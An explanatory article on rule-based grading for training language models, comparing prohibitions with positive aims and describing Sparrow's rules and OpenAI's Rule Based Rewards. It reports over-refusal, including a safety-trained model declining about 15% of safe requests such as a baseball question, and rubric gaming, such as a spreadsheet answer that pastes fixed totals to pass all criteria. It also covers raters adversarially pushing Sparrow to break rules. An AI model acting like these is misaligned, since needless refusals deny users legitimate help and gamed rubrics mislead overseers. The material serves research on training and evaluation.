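# Checking prohibitions and positive aims in rule-based AI grading

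## What does a rule-based grader check?

Rule-based grading is a way of training the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A second program, usually another language model, checks each of the model's answers against written rules. Its verdicts are turned into a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more common. Some rules forbid something, such as insulting the user, while others ask for something good, such as being helpful. An insult seems to be a yes-or-no matter, while helpfulness seems to come in degrees. Whether a machine can check both kinds of rule depends on how the grading process turns a rule into a score.

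### How a score changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can produce many different responses. Before rule-based grading begins, developers train the model on a great deal of text and then on examples of questions with answers, so that it responds in a sensible form. Some of its possible responses are still much better than others, and this training has not made the better ones reliably more likely.

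Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The model responds to a batch of prompts, and a scoring system gives each response a single number, the reward. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The slightly changed model then responds to the next batch.

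Suppose the model writes four responses to one request, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6. A simple version of the method subtracts this average from each reward to get what the field calls the advantage: +0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. For each response the parameters then move in proportion to

advantage × ∇ log p(response | prompt),

where p is the probability that the model gave to that response and ∇ log p is the direction of change that would raise it. The first response pushes the parameters toward repeating it, the second has no effect, and the last two push the parameters away.

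The model in training doesn't need to see the rules, because only the reward affects it. If the grader wrongly passes a response, the algorithm reinforces that response just as it would a good one. Training also depends only on the differences between rewards. If all four responses pass a rule, the rule adds the same amount to each reward, and the subtraction removes that amount.

Training needs more scores than people could practically supply. In *RubricEM* (2026), a system for training research assistants, a batch of 32 questions with eight responses each needs 256 scoring calls. If every step of training uses one such batch, a run of 600 steps, the length of the shorter test runs, needs 153,600 calls. A person who spent one minute on each would work for 2,560 hours, well over a year of full-time work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues,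 2026) describes a medical training set of 12,519 prompts, which the model works through five times, writing several responses to each. People also can't score the responses in advance, because the model that writes them changes after every batch.

### Where the score comes from

One common source of the score is a preference reward model. People read pairs of responses and mark the better one, and developers train a model on these comparisons until it can score any new response with a single number. The introduction to Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, gives an example in which a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to "stop overthinking it", while the other opens with "That sounds really stressful" and suggests one quick practice run. Most readers could immediately tell which reply is warmer, and a preference reward model can learn from many such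 choices without anyone defining warmth. However, because the model gives only a single number for overall quality, a developer who sees a low score cannot tell whether the response was rude, wrong or merely short.

Rule-based grading replaces a single overall judgment of a response with separate questions about it. The grader, which some papers call a verifier or a judge, is the model or person that reads the response and answers those questions. A criterion is a written rule that the grader applies to the response, and a rubric is a weighted list of criteria, often written for one particular prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a setup in which a language model answers yes or no for every criterion and a formula combines the answers into one reward. A developer can also use this kind of reward together with one based on an overall judgment, as OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior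 with Rule-Based Rewards* proposes.

The word "rubric" comes from education, where it means a marking scheme. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes from that field a distinction between rubrics that give one overall judgment, rubrics that score several dimensions separately, and "atomic" rubrics, which break quality into minimal statements that are either true or false of the response. A grader applying an atomic criterion decides only whether the response meets it, not how fully. A developer can write any rule in this yes-or-no form. "Is the response warm?" can be answered yes or no as readily as "Does the response contain an apology?" The form guarantees a verdict, but a second grader might give a different one.

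*RubricHub* (2026) separates criteria that an ordinary program can test, such as format or word count, from criteria that need a language model to read the text, such as tone or depth of reasoning. Which group a criterion belongs to does not depend on whether it forbids something or asks for it. A program can confirm that a response contains no exclamation marks as easily as it can confirm that the response contains a date.

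One source of grading criteria is a behavior specification, a document in which a developer states how its model should behave in every conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long public example, which the company revised again in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats specifications and rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. In its account, a specification sets out what matters before anyone has asked a question, and a rubric applies it to a particular question. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" because it describes the behavior the company wants but leaves open how training produces it. A sentence in a specification may therefore never become a criterion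 in a rubric.

### A student writes to a tutor

A student has failed a statistics exam. The student tells a chatbot so, adds that registration for the resit closes on 3 June, and asks for help writing to a tutor. A grader will check the response against four rules:

- It does not insult the student.
- It is not preachy.
- It mentions the resit deadline.
- It is warm and helpful.

Suppose the model opens with "Failing an exam is discouraging, and writing to your tutor now is a sensible step." It then drafts a short, polite email asking for a meeting before registration closes on 3 June. Below the draft it adds, "For next time, remember that steady revision through the term is what brings results."

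Two careful graders read this response separately. Both find the deadline and neither finds an insult, so they almost certainly agree on these two rules. They disagree about the last sentence. One reads it as a small sermon to someone who asked for help with an email and presumably knows that revision matters, while the other reads it as ordinary, kindly meant advice. Neither has made an obvious mistake, but they draw the boundary of "preachy" in different places.

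The two graders have more to disagree about with "warm and helpful." One finds the opening warm enough, while the other thinks the closing advice undoes that warmth. The email would work, but it doesn't explain what went wrong in the exam, which a tutor might want to know and the student might prefer to keep private. Shan and Shao point out that what counts as helpful depends on the user's circumstances, many of which never appear in the conversation. The rule also combines two qualities, so a grader who finds the response warm but only moderately useful has to decide what a single yes would mean.

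| Rule | Forbids or asks | Precise or vague | Would two careful graders agree here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not insult the student | Forbids | Precise | Almost certainly |
| Is not preachy | Forbids | Vague | Perhaps not |
| Mentions the resit deadline | Asks | Precise | Almost certainly |
| Is warm and helpful | Asks | Vague | Perhaps not |

Even a vague rule has clear cases. Two graders would both call a reply preachy if it opened with three paragraphs on the value of hard work, and both would find a reply of "No." neither warm nor helpful. More precise rules also have some unclear cases. Under a rule against insults, some readers would count "You obviously didn't study" as an insult, while others would see it as a blunt guess. Graders could also disagree about whether a reply "mentions the resit deadline" if it wrongly gives the date as 13 June. The rules "is not preachy" and "mentions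 the resit deadline" differ in how often a model's actual responses are unclear cases. If a model already writes polite, competent prose, many of its responses may be unclear cases for "preachy".

### Polarity and checkability

The rules in the example differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is polarity, which is whether a rule forbids something or asks for it. "Does not insult the student" and "is not preachy" are both prohibitions, because each names something that a response must not contain or do. Among the rules that ask for something, "mentions the resit deadline" is a specific requirement, because it names one definite thing that the response must contain. "Is warm and helpful" is a positive aim, an open-ended good that a response can achieve to a greater or lesser degree.

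Whether a rule is a prohibition or a positive aim depends on what it is about, and grammar is a poor guide to that. "Does not omit the resit deadline" contains a "not", but a grader still has to look for the deadline and pass the response if it is there. Real specifications also include prohibitions within positive aims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a section on a positive aim, "Be warm", directly before one on a prohibition, "Don't make unprompted personal comments". Yet one example under "Be warm" concerns a teenager who complains of being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late, and the document marks one possible reply as a violation because it takes "an almost lecturing tone". That is very nearly the rule against preachiness. An author who wants to discourage lecturing can write a prohibition or make it part of an aim, and a lecture is about as hard for the grader to recognize either way.

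A rule is checkable to the extent that competent graders, given only the rule and the response, reach the same correct verdict with reasonable effort. The verdict must be correct as well as shared, because two graders can make the same mistake, such as taking a long email for a helpful one. Correctness is straightforward for the deadline, which is either in the text or missing. For warmth, the nearest thing to a correct verdict is probably what the rule's author would say after careful thought, which is a weaker standard. Effort matters because of the number of verdicts needed. A panel of experienced tutors might settle whether a reply was warm after an hour's discussion, but that is impractical for 153,600 verdicts.

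OpenAI's account of how it writes the *Model Spec* includes a test close to this definition. Given a realistic prompt, a reader should be able to write an answer that another reader recognizes as "clearly inside or outside the lines", with some allowance for judgment calls at the margins. In the same account, "Be honest" is a good value but falls short of "a complete decision procedure". The requirement can be stricter for rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a method for generating them automatically, recommends leaving out criteria that are too subjective or complex for a simple grading model to apply reliably. Under that advice, a rule with low checkability gets no score rather than a noisy one, and some other part of training has to protect whatever the rule was meant to protect.

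The usual comparison between "Do not insult the user" and "be warm and helpful" does not show what makes a rule checkable, because the first is a precise prohibition and the second is a vague aim. If graders do better on the insult rule, the reason could be that it is a prohibition or that it is precise. The two remaining rules, a vague prohibition on preachiness and a precise aim about the deadline, can separate these explanations. Graders should agree more about preachiness if prohibitions are easier to check, and more about the deadline if precise rules are.

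The student's case suggests that precision is what makes a rule easier to check, but one invented response with guessed verdicts isn't evidence. The case also doesn't rule out a smaller effect from whether a rule forbids something or asks for it. Prohibitions might tend to be precise in practice, because an author who forbids something usually has a definite thing in mind, or a prohibition might be somewhat easier to check than an equally precise aim. The question is how much of the apparent advantage of prohibitions comes from forbidding and how much from the precision that often accompanies it.

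## Why might a prohibition be easier to check than a positive aim?

The simplest reason to think a prohibition is easier to check than a positive aim, regardless of how precise the rule is, is that one violation is enough to fail a response. If a grader finds an insult, the response breaks the rule against insults however courteous the rest is, and the grader can quote the insult so that others can confirm it. One passage rarely settles whether a response "is warm and helpful", because a single warm sentence doesn't make the whole response warm. This reason applies only to failing verdicts, though, and graders also have to give passing ones.

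### What one sentence can prove

A grader needs to find only one banned item to show that a response violates a prohibition, and only one required item to show that it meets a specific requirement. Showing that a response complies with a prohibition or fails a requirement takes more work, because the grader has to read the whole response before concluding that the item is absent.

| Rule | What proves a pass | What proves a fail |
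|---|---|---|
| Does not insult the student | Reading every sentence and finding no insult | One insult |
| Mentions the resit deadline | One mention | Reading every sentence and finding no mention |
| Is warm | A judgment of the whole response | Usually a judgment of the whole response |

Violations are easy to prove when a rule forbids something, whereas compliance is easy to prove when a rule requires something definite. In training, a passing verdict earns the reward. A grader who passes a response for stating the deadline can point to the sentence that states it, but one who passes a response for containing no insults has nothing to point to, so anyone who doubts the verdict must reread the response.

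A grader checking for insults is more likely to fail a harmless reply by mistake when the reply is long. Suppose it mistakes 1% of harmless sentences for insults, and that these mistakes are independent. A harmless reply of 30 sentences then passes with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so the grader wrongly fails about a quarter of such replies. With a rule that requires a reply to mention the deadline, the grader can instead pass replies that should fail. If it independently mistakes 1% of irrelevant sentences for a mention of the deadline, it passes about a quarter of 30-sentence replies that omit it.

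The reward that Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built in *Eat Your Precision* gives an idea of how much checking it takes to certify a whole response. Their grader splits the response into units of about one sentence and judges whether each is factually correct and necessary. To judge necessity, it compares every unit with every criterion in the rubric. Grading a 20-sentence response against ten criteria would take 200 comparisons and 20 judgments of fact, whereas an ordinary rubric takes ten verdicts.

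The grader in Ryu and colleagues' work in effect enforces two prohibitions, one on false sentences and one on unnecessary sentences. When they compared candidate graders with stronger models, judgments of necessity correlated only moderately, and less well than judgments of factual correctness. Both rules forbid something and apply to every sentence, so the difference between prohibitions and positive aims can't explain the gap. It is more likely that "unnecessary" is vaguer than "false", although agreement with a stronger model is only a proxy for accuracy.

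### Where the line falls

Another advantage of prohibitions seems to be that they have a natural cutoff at zero. The author of a rule against insults doesn't need to say how many are too many. Warmth has no natural cutoff, and more of it isn't always better. Five sentences of sympathy before the draft email would annoy a student in a hurry. An author who wants a yes-or-no verdict on warmth therefore has to choose a cutoff. Two graders could agree about which of two replies is warmer and still disagree about whether either is warm enough.

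A limit of zero helps only when graders can recognize a single violation, which they often can't with preachiness. Ryu and colleagues faced the same difficulty with unnecessary sentences. Their method gives each criterion one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. If two sentences both give the resit deadline, each gets half. A sentence counts as necessary when its total credit reaches a threshold set by the grader. Even a rule that allows no unnecessary sentences therefore needs a cutoff for what counts as unnecessary.

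Negative wording alone doesn't give a criterion a clear limit of zero violations. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026), on training research assistants, includes instructions for a model that writes grading criteria. The model is told to avoid "mirror" pairs such as "Provides clear explanations" and "Lacks clear explanations", and to use negative criteria only for active mistakes, not missing features. This advice is sound because a grader applying "Lacks clear explanations" must still decide how clear is clear enough.

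The best level of a good quality also depends on the user and on the other qualities the response should have. Detail that helps a beginner slows down an expert, and a longer expression of sympathy makes an email warmer but less concise. Whether an insult is a fault depends less on these things, but many other faults are faults only in some contexts. *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert-written rubrics for professional questions, gives the example of a criterion that deducts points if "The response discusses IRC Section 355", a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the prompt. An expert might require the same discussion for another prompt.

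Even so, this criterion is very easy to check, because the expert has already worked out what the context implies and the grader only has to look for a discussion of Section 355. An author can do the same for a positive rule, for example by reading the student's message and writing "mentions the resit deadline". *PRBench* sets the same standard for positive and negative criteria, that a majority of readers should agree on the verdict. When a rule depends on context, it is harder to write a single version for every conversation, whether the rule is a prohibition or a positive aim.

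### Cheng's case for prohibitions

Cheng (2026) makes the most ambitious case that prohibitions are easier to check in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without new experiments. Cheng argues that no finite set of rules or examples can capture what people prefer, because the ideal level of each quality they value depends on the levels of the others. In Cheng's account, prohibitions are discrete, since each either applies or doesn't, and a grader can verify each one without knowing everything else the user wants. They are also independent of one another, stable across contexts and finite in number. Cheng's examples include false statements, self-contradictions, instructions for violence and departures from a requested format.

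Cheng's comparison is uneven because polarity, precision and the form of the question all change together. The positive side is the question "which response is better?", which developers use to train preference reward models, and the negative side is a set of fairly precise written rules. The rule against preachiness is not discrete, and readers interpret it differently, while the positive rule about the deadline is as discrete and verifiable as anything on Cheng's list. That list also includes following a requested format, which is itself something a user asks for.

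Cheng also cites experiments in which training on negative feedback alone worked surprisingly well. In one, researchers penalized a model's wrong solutions to mathematics problems without rewarding the right ones, and the results matched those of standard methods that do both. This is evidence about how much a model can learn from having its answers marked wrong, but not about how hard it is to identify a wrong answer. A program that compares an answer with the known solution identifies right and wrong answers in the same step.

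Support for the view that prohibitions are easier to check comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who argued that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can prove it. Cheng infers that knowing something to be wrong is more secure than knowing something to be right. However, Popper's asymmetry concerns claims about an unlimited number of cases. An email is finite, so a grader who reads all of it can confirm the claim "this email contains no insult" as well as refute it.

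The asymmetry does apply to claims about the model as a whole. "This model never insults users" covers conversations that haven't happened yet, so one transcript can refute it but no amount of testing can prove it. The same is true of "this model is always warm", which one cold reply refutes. The asymmetry comes from the words "never" and "always", which a developer can use with either kind of rule. It offers little reassurance about prohibitions, because developers most want to establish that the model complies, and testing can't prove that.

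### Silence breaks no prohibition

Cheng makes a further claim, that prohibitions converge. Each new one removes some responses from the permitted set, and after enough of them any response that remains is "approximately acceptable". Let Fₙ be the set of responses that break none of the first n prohibitions. Then

Fₙ₊₁ ⊆ Fₙ,

because a new prohibition can remove responses but never restore one. This much is true, though it is true of requirements as well: "mentions the resit deadline" also shrinks the set. The difficulty is with what remains. Cheng's sample prohibitions are on generating malware, fabricating citations, revealing private data and contradicting established facts. An empty response does none of these things, and it will not break the next prohibition on the list either. It belongs to Fₙ however large n becomes.

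Cheng counts it as an advantage that prohibitions never conflict with one another. The philosopher Stove (2009), in *Popper on Scientific Statements*, points out that two statements denying that something exists can contradict each other only if one of them also asserts that something exists. "There are no black ravens" and "there are no non-black ravens" are both true if there are no ravens. Similarly, a developer can add any number of prohibitions on the content of a response without contradiction, but only because an empty response, which nobody wants, satisfies them all.

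A rule worded as a prohibition can still set a positive aim. If a developer added "do not leave the request unanswered", the grader would have to decide how much of an answer is enough, which is also what makes helpfulness hard to check.

Cheng's better reply is that a model doesn't choose at random from the permitted set. It has already learned to write sensible prose, so once training suppresses the bad responses, most of the remaining probability should go to good ones. Whether it does depends on the request. Suppose that of every 100 replies a model would give to the student, 68 are useful and clean, 30 break some prohibition, and two are nearly empty, such as refusals to help. If training removes the 30 and leaves the rest in proportion, 97% of what remains is useful. For a request on a sensitive subject, suppose six replies are useful and clean, 92 break some prohibition, and two are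 nearly empty. Removing the 92 leaves eight, and a quarter of those are nearly empty. Prohibitions therefore work well on their own when the model's ordinary responses are mostly fine, and work worst when most of those responses break a prohibition.

Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone are "inherently positive and may resist negative specification", and proposes using training on preferences for these qualities and prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. This division is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the convergence claim, because if every response that broke no prohibition were acceptable, training on preferences would add little.

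### Can anyone list every fault?

Convergence also requires that someone could finish listing the faults. Cheng thinks this is possible in principle, while Mahmoud and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that authors can list what a response should include far more easily than all the ways it can go wrong. Any such list is technically finite because responses have a maximum length, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 500 tokens, which is too many for anyone to sort.

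*RubricCraft* (2026) uses an invented example to show how a short list of criteria fails in practice. A user asks an AI system to add a Total column to the third-quarter sheet of a sales workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric has three criteria: the column exists, each total equals the sum of its row, and no other sheet is modified. One attempt uses formulas, while another pastes in the totals as fixed numbers. The fixed numbers meet all three criteria, but they will be wrong as soon as somebody corrects a monthly figure. A third attempt gets the formulas right but also restyles a header on another sheet, and graders may disagree about whether that counts as a modification. The rubric's author could have anticipated either problem, but neither is apparent from the rubric alone.

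*Rubricon* turns this experience into a procedure. A model writes a deliberately weak response that satisfies the current rubric, a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric flags what is wrong with it, and another step converts the valid complaints into new yes-or-no criteria. According to the instructions, some complaints will concern only that response and don't deserve a general rule. The procedure can show that the latest attempt to get around the rubric has failed, but not that the list of criteria is complete.

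The dispute is partly about what to count. Factual errors are one item if the rule is "contains no false statement", but an endless number if the author has to name each error. A general prohibition can cover faults that nobody foresaw, and Ryu and colleagues rely on this when they test every sentence for truth and necessity without a list of specific faults. Their approach requires more judgments, and graders agree less about necessity. It is therefore difficult to have all of Cheng's properties at once. Narrow prohibitions are easy to check but leave gaps, and closing those gaps with a few broad prohibitions requires the kind of judgment that prohibitions were supposed to avoid. The exception is when a developer decides what belongs on the list. A company can state exactly which categories of content its model must not produce, and the list is then complete as a statement of company policy,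 though not necessarily as a list of harms.

### Runs that have not ended

Computer science has a version of the contrast between prohibitions and positive aims that doesn't depend on vague words. A safety property of a program states that some bad thing never happens, such as two processes being in the same section of code at once when only one is allowed. A liveness property states that some good thing eventually happens, such as the program finishing. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport explains in *Session 9 Liveness* that a finite part of a run is enough to show that a safety property has failed, but showing that a liveness property has failed takes the entire run, which may be infinite.

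*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definition of liveness that the field adopted and a formal definition of safety. A run σ is an infinite sequence of states, σᵢ is its first i states, and P is the set of runs that have a given property.

- P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢ followed by any continuation β is also outside P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

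A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable step, and nothing later can repair it. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) identifies that step as the last one in the shortest beginning of the run that breaks the rule. A liveness property can still be satisfied at any point in a run, because some continuation would bring about the good thing it requires. That good thing needn't occur at any one moment. It can consist of endlessly repeated progress, which is perhaps the closest formal analogue of an aim such as helpfulness.

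Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a correct program never finishes with a wrong answer (safety) and eventually finishes (liveness). The workbook request also divides into leaving the other sheets alone (safety) and adding the column (liveness). The safety half can be trivial to satisfy on its own. Lamport notes that an algorithm keeps two processes from entering the restricted code together if neither ever enters it.

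This difference matters less once a response is finished. If the model insults the student partway through a response, it has already broken a rule against insults, but if it hasn't yet mentioned a required deadline, it still can. Once the response is complete, the grader can check both rules. Warmth is still hard to grade because graders understand it differently, and more text wouldn't settle that.

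The same contrast applies to an agent, a model that carries out a long task through many separate actions. Suppose an agent spends several days moving a company's records to a new database, with instructions to complete the move and never to delete a record without a backup. A monitoring program can detect a forbidden deletion when it happens and halt the run. It can also confirm that the move is complete before the run ends. But until then, the program can't establish that the agent has failed to complete the move, because the agent may still finish it, or that the agent has obeyed the prohibition for the whole run, because it may still delete a record without a backup.

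A deadline removes much of this difference. Lamport observes that "terminates in less than a billion years" is a safety property, since an observer needs to watch only the first billion years. "Complete the move by Friday" is still a positive instruction, but a monitor can likewise record a failure once the deadline passes. A deadline does little for "be helpful to the staff", because the graders would still have to agree on whether the agent had been helpful.

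## How do rule-based rewards turn a policy into yes-or-no checks?

Developers can train a model on written rules without first settling what "helpful" means. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (2022) and OpenAI's training method Rule Based Rewards (2024) both use one grader for the written rules and a preference reward model for overall quality. OpenAI's method breaks a policy into smaller questions than Sparrow's rules do and needs far fewer human judgments.

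### Sparrow's 23 rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided three broad goals for their chatbot Sparrow (to be helpful, correct and harmless) into 23 rules. Each rule is short and makes sense on its own, because a rater would judge one rule at a time. One rule is "Do not make statements which are threatening." Another forbids financial advice but allows answers to general questions about investment. The team took most of the rules about harm from research on abusive language, since the untrained chatbot seldom produced such language unprovoked. They based most of the helpfulness rules on faults they saw often, such as repetition.

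Twenty of Sparrow's 23 rules are prohibitions, if "Only make statements that could plausibly be true" counts as one. The other three require a response to make sense, stay on topic and clearly address the user's questions. The prohibitions on medical and legal advice also require Sparrow to suggest a doctor or a lawyer instead.

To collect examples of violations, the team showed a paid rater one rule and asked the rater to talk Sparrow into breaking it. The rater then judged whether Sparrow had broken the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The team discarded the "unsure" ratings and reduced the rest to a yes or a no. This produced 14,576 conversations, many with violations that would rarely have come up in ordinary chat.

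DeepMind then trained a classifier on these ratings. It takes a conversation, the text of one rule and the question of whether Sparrow followed that rule, and outputs a probability. Because the rule is part of the input, one classifier can handle all 23 rules.

The preference reward model was trained on data from a different task, in which raters picked the best of several replies. They often disagreed. With three replies to choose from, they agreed on the best one 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for random picks.

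### Combining the two scores

Before answering, Sparrow writes eight candidate responses, four with the help of search results and four without. It shows the user the candidate with the highest value of

R = e^P / (e^P + e^A) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n),

where P is the candidate's preference score, A is the average preference score on a set of test responses, and rᵢ is the estimated probability that the candidate follows rule i. The fraction is the predicted chance that a person would prefer this candidate to an average response, so it equals 0.5 for an average one. The rest is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities, which falls further than an ordinary average when one of them is very low.

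Breaking one rule lowers the geometric mean, but not enough to disqualify a response. Suppose a candidate follows each of 22 rules with probability 0.98 and the last with probability only 0.01. Its geometric mean is 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a candidate that is equally safe on all 23. The score multiplies this mean by the probability that people would prefer the response to an average one, so the safe candidate scores 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49 if it has average appeal. The rule-breaking candidate scores higher if people would prefer it to an average response more than about 61% of the time.

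For reinforcement learning, the team instead put the preference and rule scores on comparable scales, added the preference score to the average rule score, and subtracted penalties for length and bad formatting. A high preference score could therefore offset a broken rule during training too.

Raters who tried to make the finished Sparrow system break a named rule judged that they succeeded in 8% of conversations. The rate covers 18 of the 23 rules, and because the raters were trying to cause violations, it doesn't show much about how often ordinary users would meet one. Training made Sparrow more resistant on some rules, but not on those about stereotypes, subtle bias, insults, or medical and legal advice.

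Insults are a surprising item on that list, since a rule against them seems easy to check. Glaese and colleagues suspect that the classifier had too few examples to learn the rule well. To protect raters from distressing material, the team collected only 562 ratings for the insult rule, compared with 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions.

The preference scores may also have contributed. Many of the people who gave preferences had never worked on the rules and might have picked rule-breaking replies without noticing. When the team trained a version on preference scores alone, people liked its responses much more, but it broke more rules. Adding the rule scores to the reward brought violations back down, as did adding hostile conversations to the training data.

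### From a policy to 21 propositions

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid collecting human judgments for every rule. Such judgments are expensive, go out of date when a company changes its policy, and reflect the raters' own assumptions when the instructions are vague. In one of OpenAI's experiments, for example, some raters favored responses to people in distress that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

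OpenAI's method starts from two documents. A content policy sorts users' requests into categories, which in the experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behavior policy then assigns each category one of three types of response:

- A *hard refusal* apologizes briefly and states that the model can't help.
- A *soft refusal*, for requests about self-harm, also acknowledges the user's emotional state.
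- To *comply* is to answer the request.

The content policy calls for a hard refusal when a user asks for hateful text, but an answer when a user asks to have a hateful message classified. The policy was a simplified example, though it was about as detailed as a real one.

Mu and colleagues observed that language models do better on small, specific questions, such as whether a text contains an apology. So they wrote 21 propositions, each true or false of a response, for a grader to check instead of rating the response against both documents. The table gives the status of six of them. A dash means the policy doesn't use the proposition to classify that type of response.

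| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| Contains judgmental language | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | — |
| Contains a short apology | Required | — | — |
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | Undesired | Required | — |
| Gives a complete and accurate response | Unacceptable | — | Desired |
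| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | Must be false | — | — |

A proposition describes a feature that a response may have, without forbidding or requiring it. The policy prohibits "Encourages the user to seek professional help" when someone wants help with a crime, and specifically requires it when someone mentions self-harm. The grader looks for the same feature in both cases, and the policy then determines whether finding it is good or bad. In this design, the difficulty of a check depends on which features the policy's writers chose to name and has little to do with whether those features are forbidden or required.

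A response falls into one of five classes, depending on which combination of propositions is true of it. An *ideal* response has every required property and no unwanted ones. A response with *minimum acceptable style* behaves correctly but has minor style faults. The other three classes are for responses that behave wrongly but still make sense, those that don't follow from the conversation, and those with disallowed content.

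The grader is a language model that receives a few worked examples and must answer "yes" or "no". The system records the probability of each answer instead of the answer itself, so an uncertain yes counts for less than a confident one. The probability measures confidence, not severity, so a mild insult and a vicious one get the same value if the grader is equally sure that both are insulting.

The researchers still had to check the grader, so they labeled 518 responses by hand and rewrote its instructions until its answers matched the labels well enough. When the grader misunderstood a proposition, they could edit the instructions for it, whereas a misunderstanding among human raters might mean collecting the data again.

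### One refusal through the calculation

Suppose the student who failed the statistics exam asks for malware to break into the university's records and change the mark. The content policy classes this as a request for criminal advice, and the behavior policy calls for a hard refusal. The model might write any of three responses:

- a plain refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
- a scolding refusal: "I can't help with that, and you should be ashamed of asking."
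- the malware.

The total reward for each is

R_total = R_preference + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_N φ_N,

where R_preference is the preference reward model's score. Each φ is a feature, meaning the probability of one proposition or one class, and each w is the weight of that feature. The sum of the weighted features is the rule-based reward. For hard refusals the real function has 20 features, from 15 propositions and the five classes. The example below uses only four, and all of its weights, probabilities and scores are made up.

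| | Weight | Plain refusal | Scolding refusal | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | +0.5 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| States inability to comply | +1.0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Contains judgmental language | −1.5 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Contains disallowed content | −2.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| **Rule-based reward** | | 1.43 | −0.37 | −1.95 |
| **Preference score** | | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
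| **Total reward** | | 1.63 | 0.03 | −0.45 |

For the plain refusal, the rule-based reward is 0.5 × 0.98 + 1.0 × 0.99 − 1.5 × 0.02 − 2.0 × 0.01 = 1.43. The preference reward model in this method learns only from judgments of helpfulness, so in the example it ranks the malware response first, and the rule-based reward reverses that order.

The class probabilities are useful because a weighted sum of propositions can't easily require a response to meet several conditions at once. To estimate the probability that a response is ideal, the system multiplies the probabilities that each condition holds, then rescales the results so that the five class probabilities add up to one. Before rescaling, the plain refusal gets 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.94. The scolding refusal gets 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.99, or about 0.01, even though it also refuses.

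The weights come from examples with a known order. For each of about 6,700 prompts, OpenAI had a language model write four responses of chosen quality. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one with the disallowed content. Since the policy determines which response is better, nobody has to rank them. For every pair in which response a is better than response b, the fitting procedure computes the hinge loss

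max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

and chooses the weights that make its average as small as possible. The loss for a pair is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. In the example, the plain refusal leads the scolding one by 1.60, so that pair adds nothing. The scolding refusal leads the malware by only 0.48, which leaves a loss of 0.52. Changing the weight on disallowed content from −2 to about −2.55 would remove it.

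With so few weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. The hinge loss also limits the influence of the rules, because widening a lead that is already large enough does not reduce the loss. OpenAI wants the rules to enforce the safety policy but alter the final score no more than necessary, so that the preference score can still guide matters such as writing style.

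The researchers also set the weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for a disallowed one, and then tried weights ten times as large. The resulting models generally refused more safe requests than the model with fitted weights, although some were safer.

### Fewer unsafe answers, or fewer refusals

Mu and colleagues compared three models about the size of GPT-4. One was trained only on helpfulness data, another was also trained on human judgments of safety, and the third used the rule-based reward. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. They classed 283 of the prompts as ones to answer and 70 as ones to refuse.

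| Model | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

"Not unsafe" is the share of responses without disallowed content, and "not over-refusing" is the share of safe requests that the model didn't decline. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, so it is high only when both are.

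The model trained on human safety data never produced disallowed content in this test, but it refused about 15% of safe requests. For example, it responded with an apology and a refusal when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, while the model trained with the rule-based reward answered the question. The rule-based model scored 2.7 points lower on safety than the human-data model and 12.3 points higher on avoiding over-refusal.

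Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. F1 weights them equally, but a company that considered one piece of working malware worse than a hundred needless refusals might choose the human-data model. Human data could also have produced a better model than this one, which was a corrected version of a model that had refused everything. The two sources of reward can work together. In a separate experiment with smaller models, adding the rule-based reward to a human-data reward model cut over-refusals by 16%.

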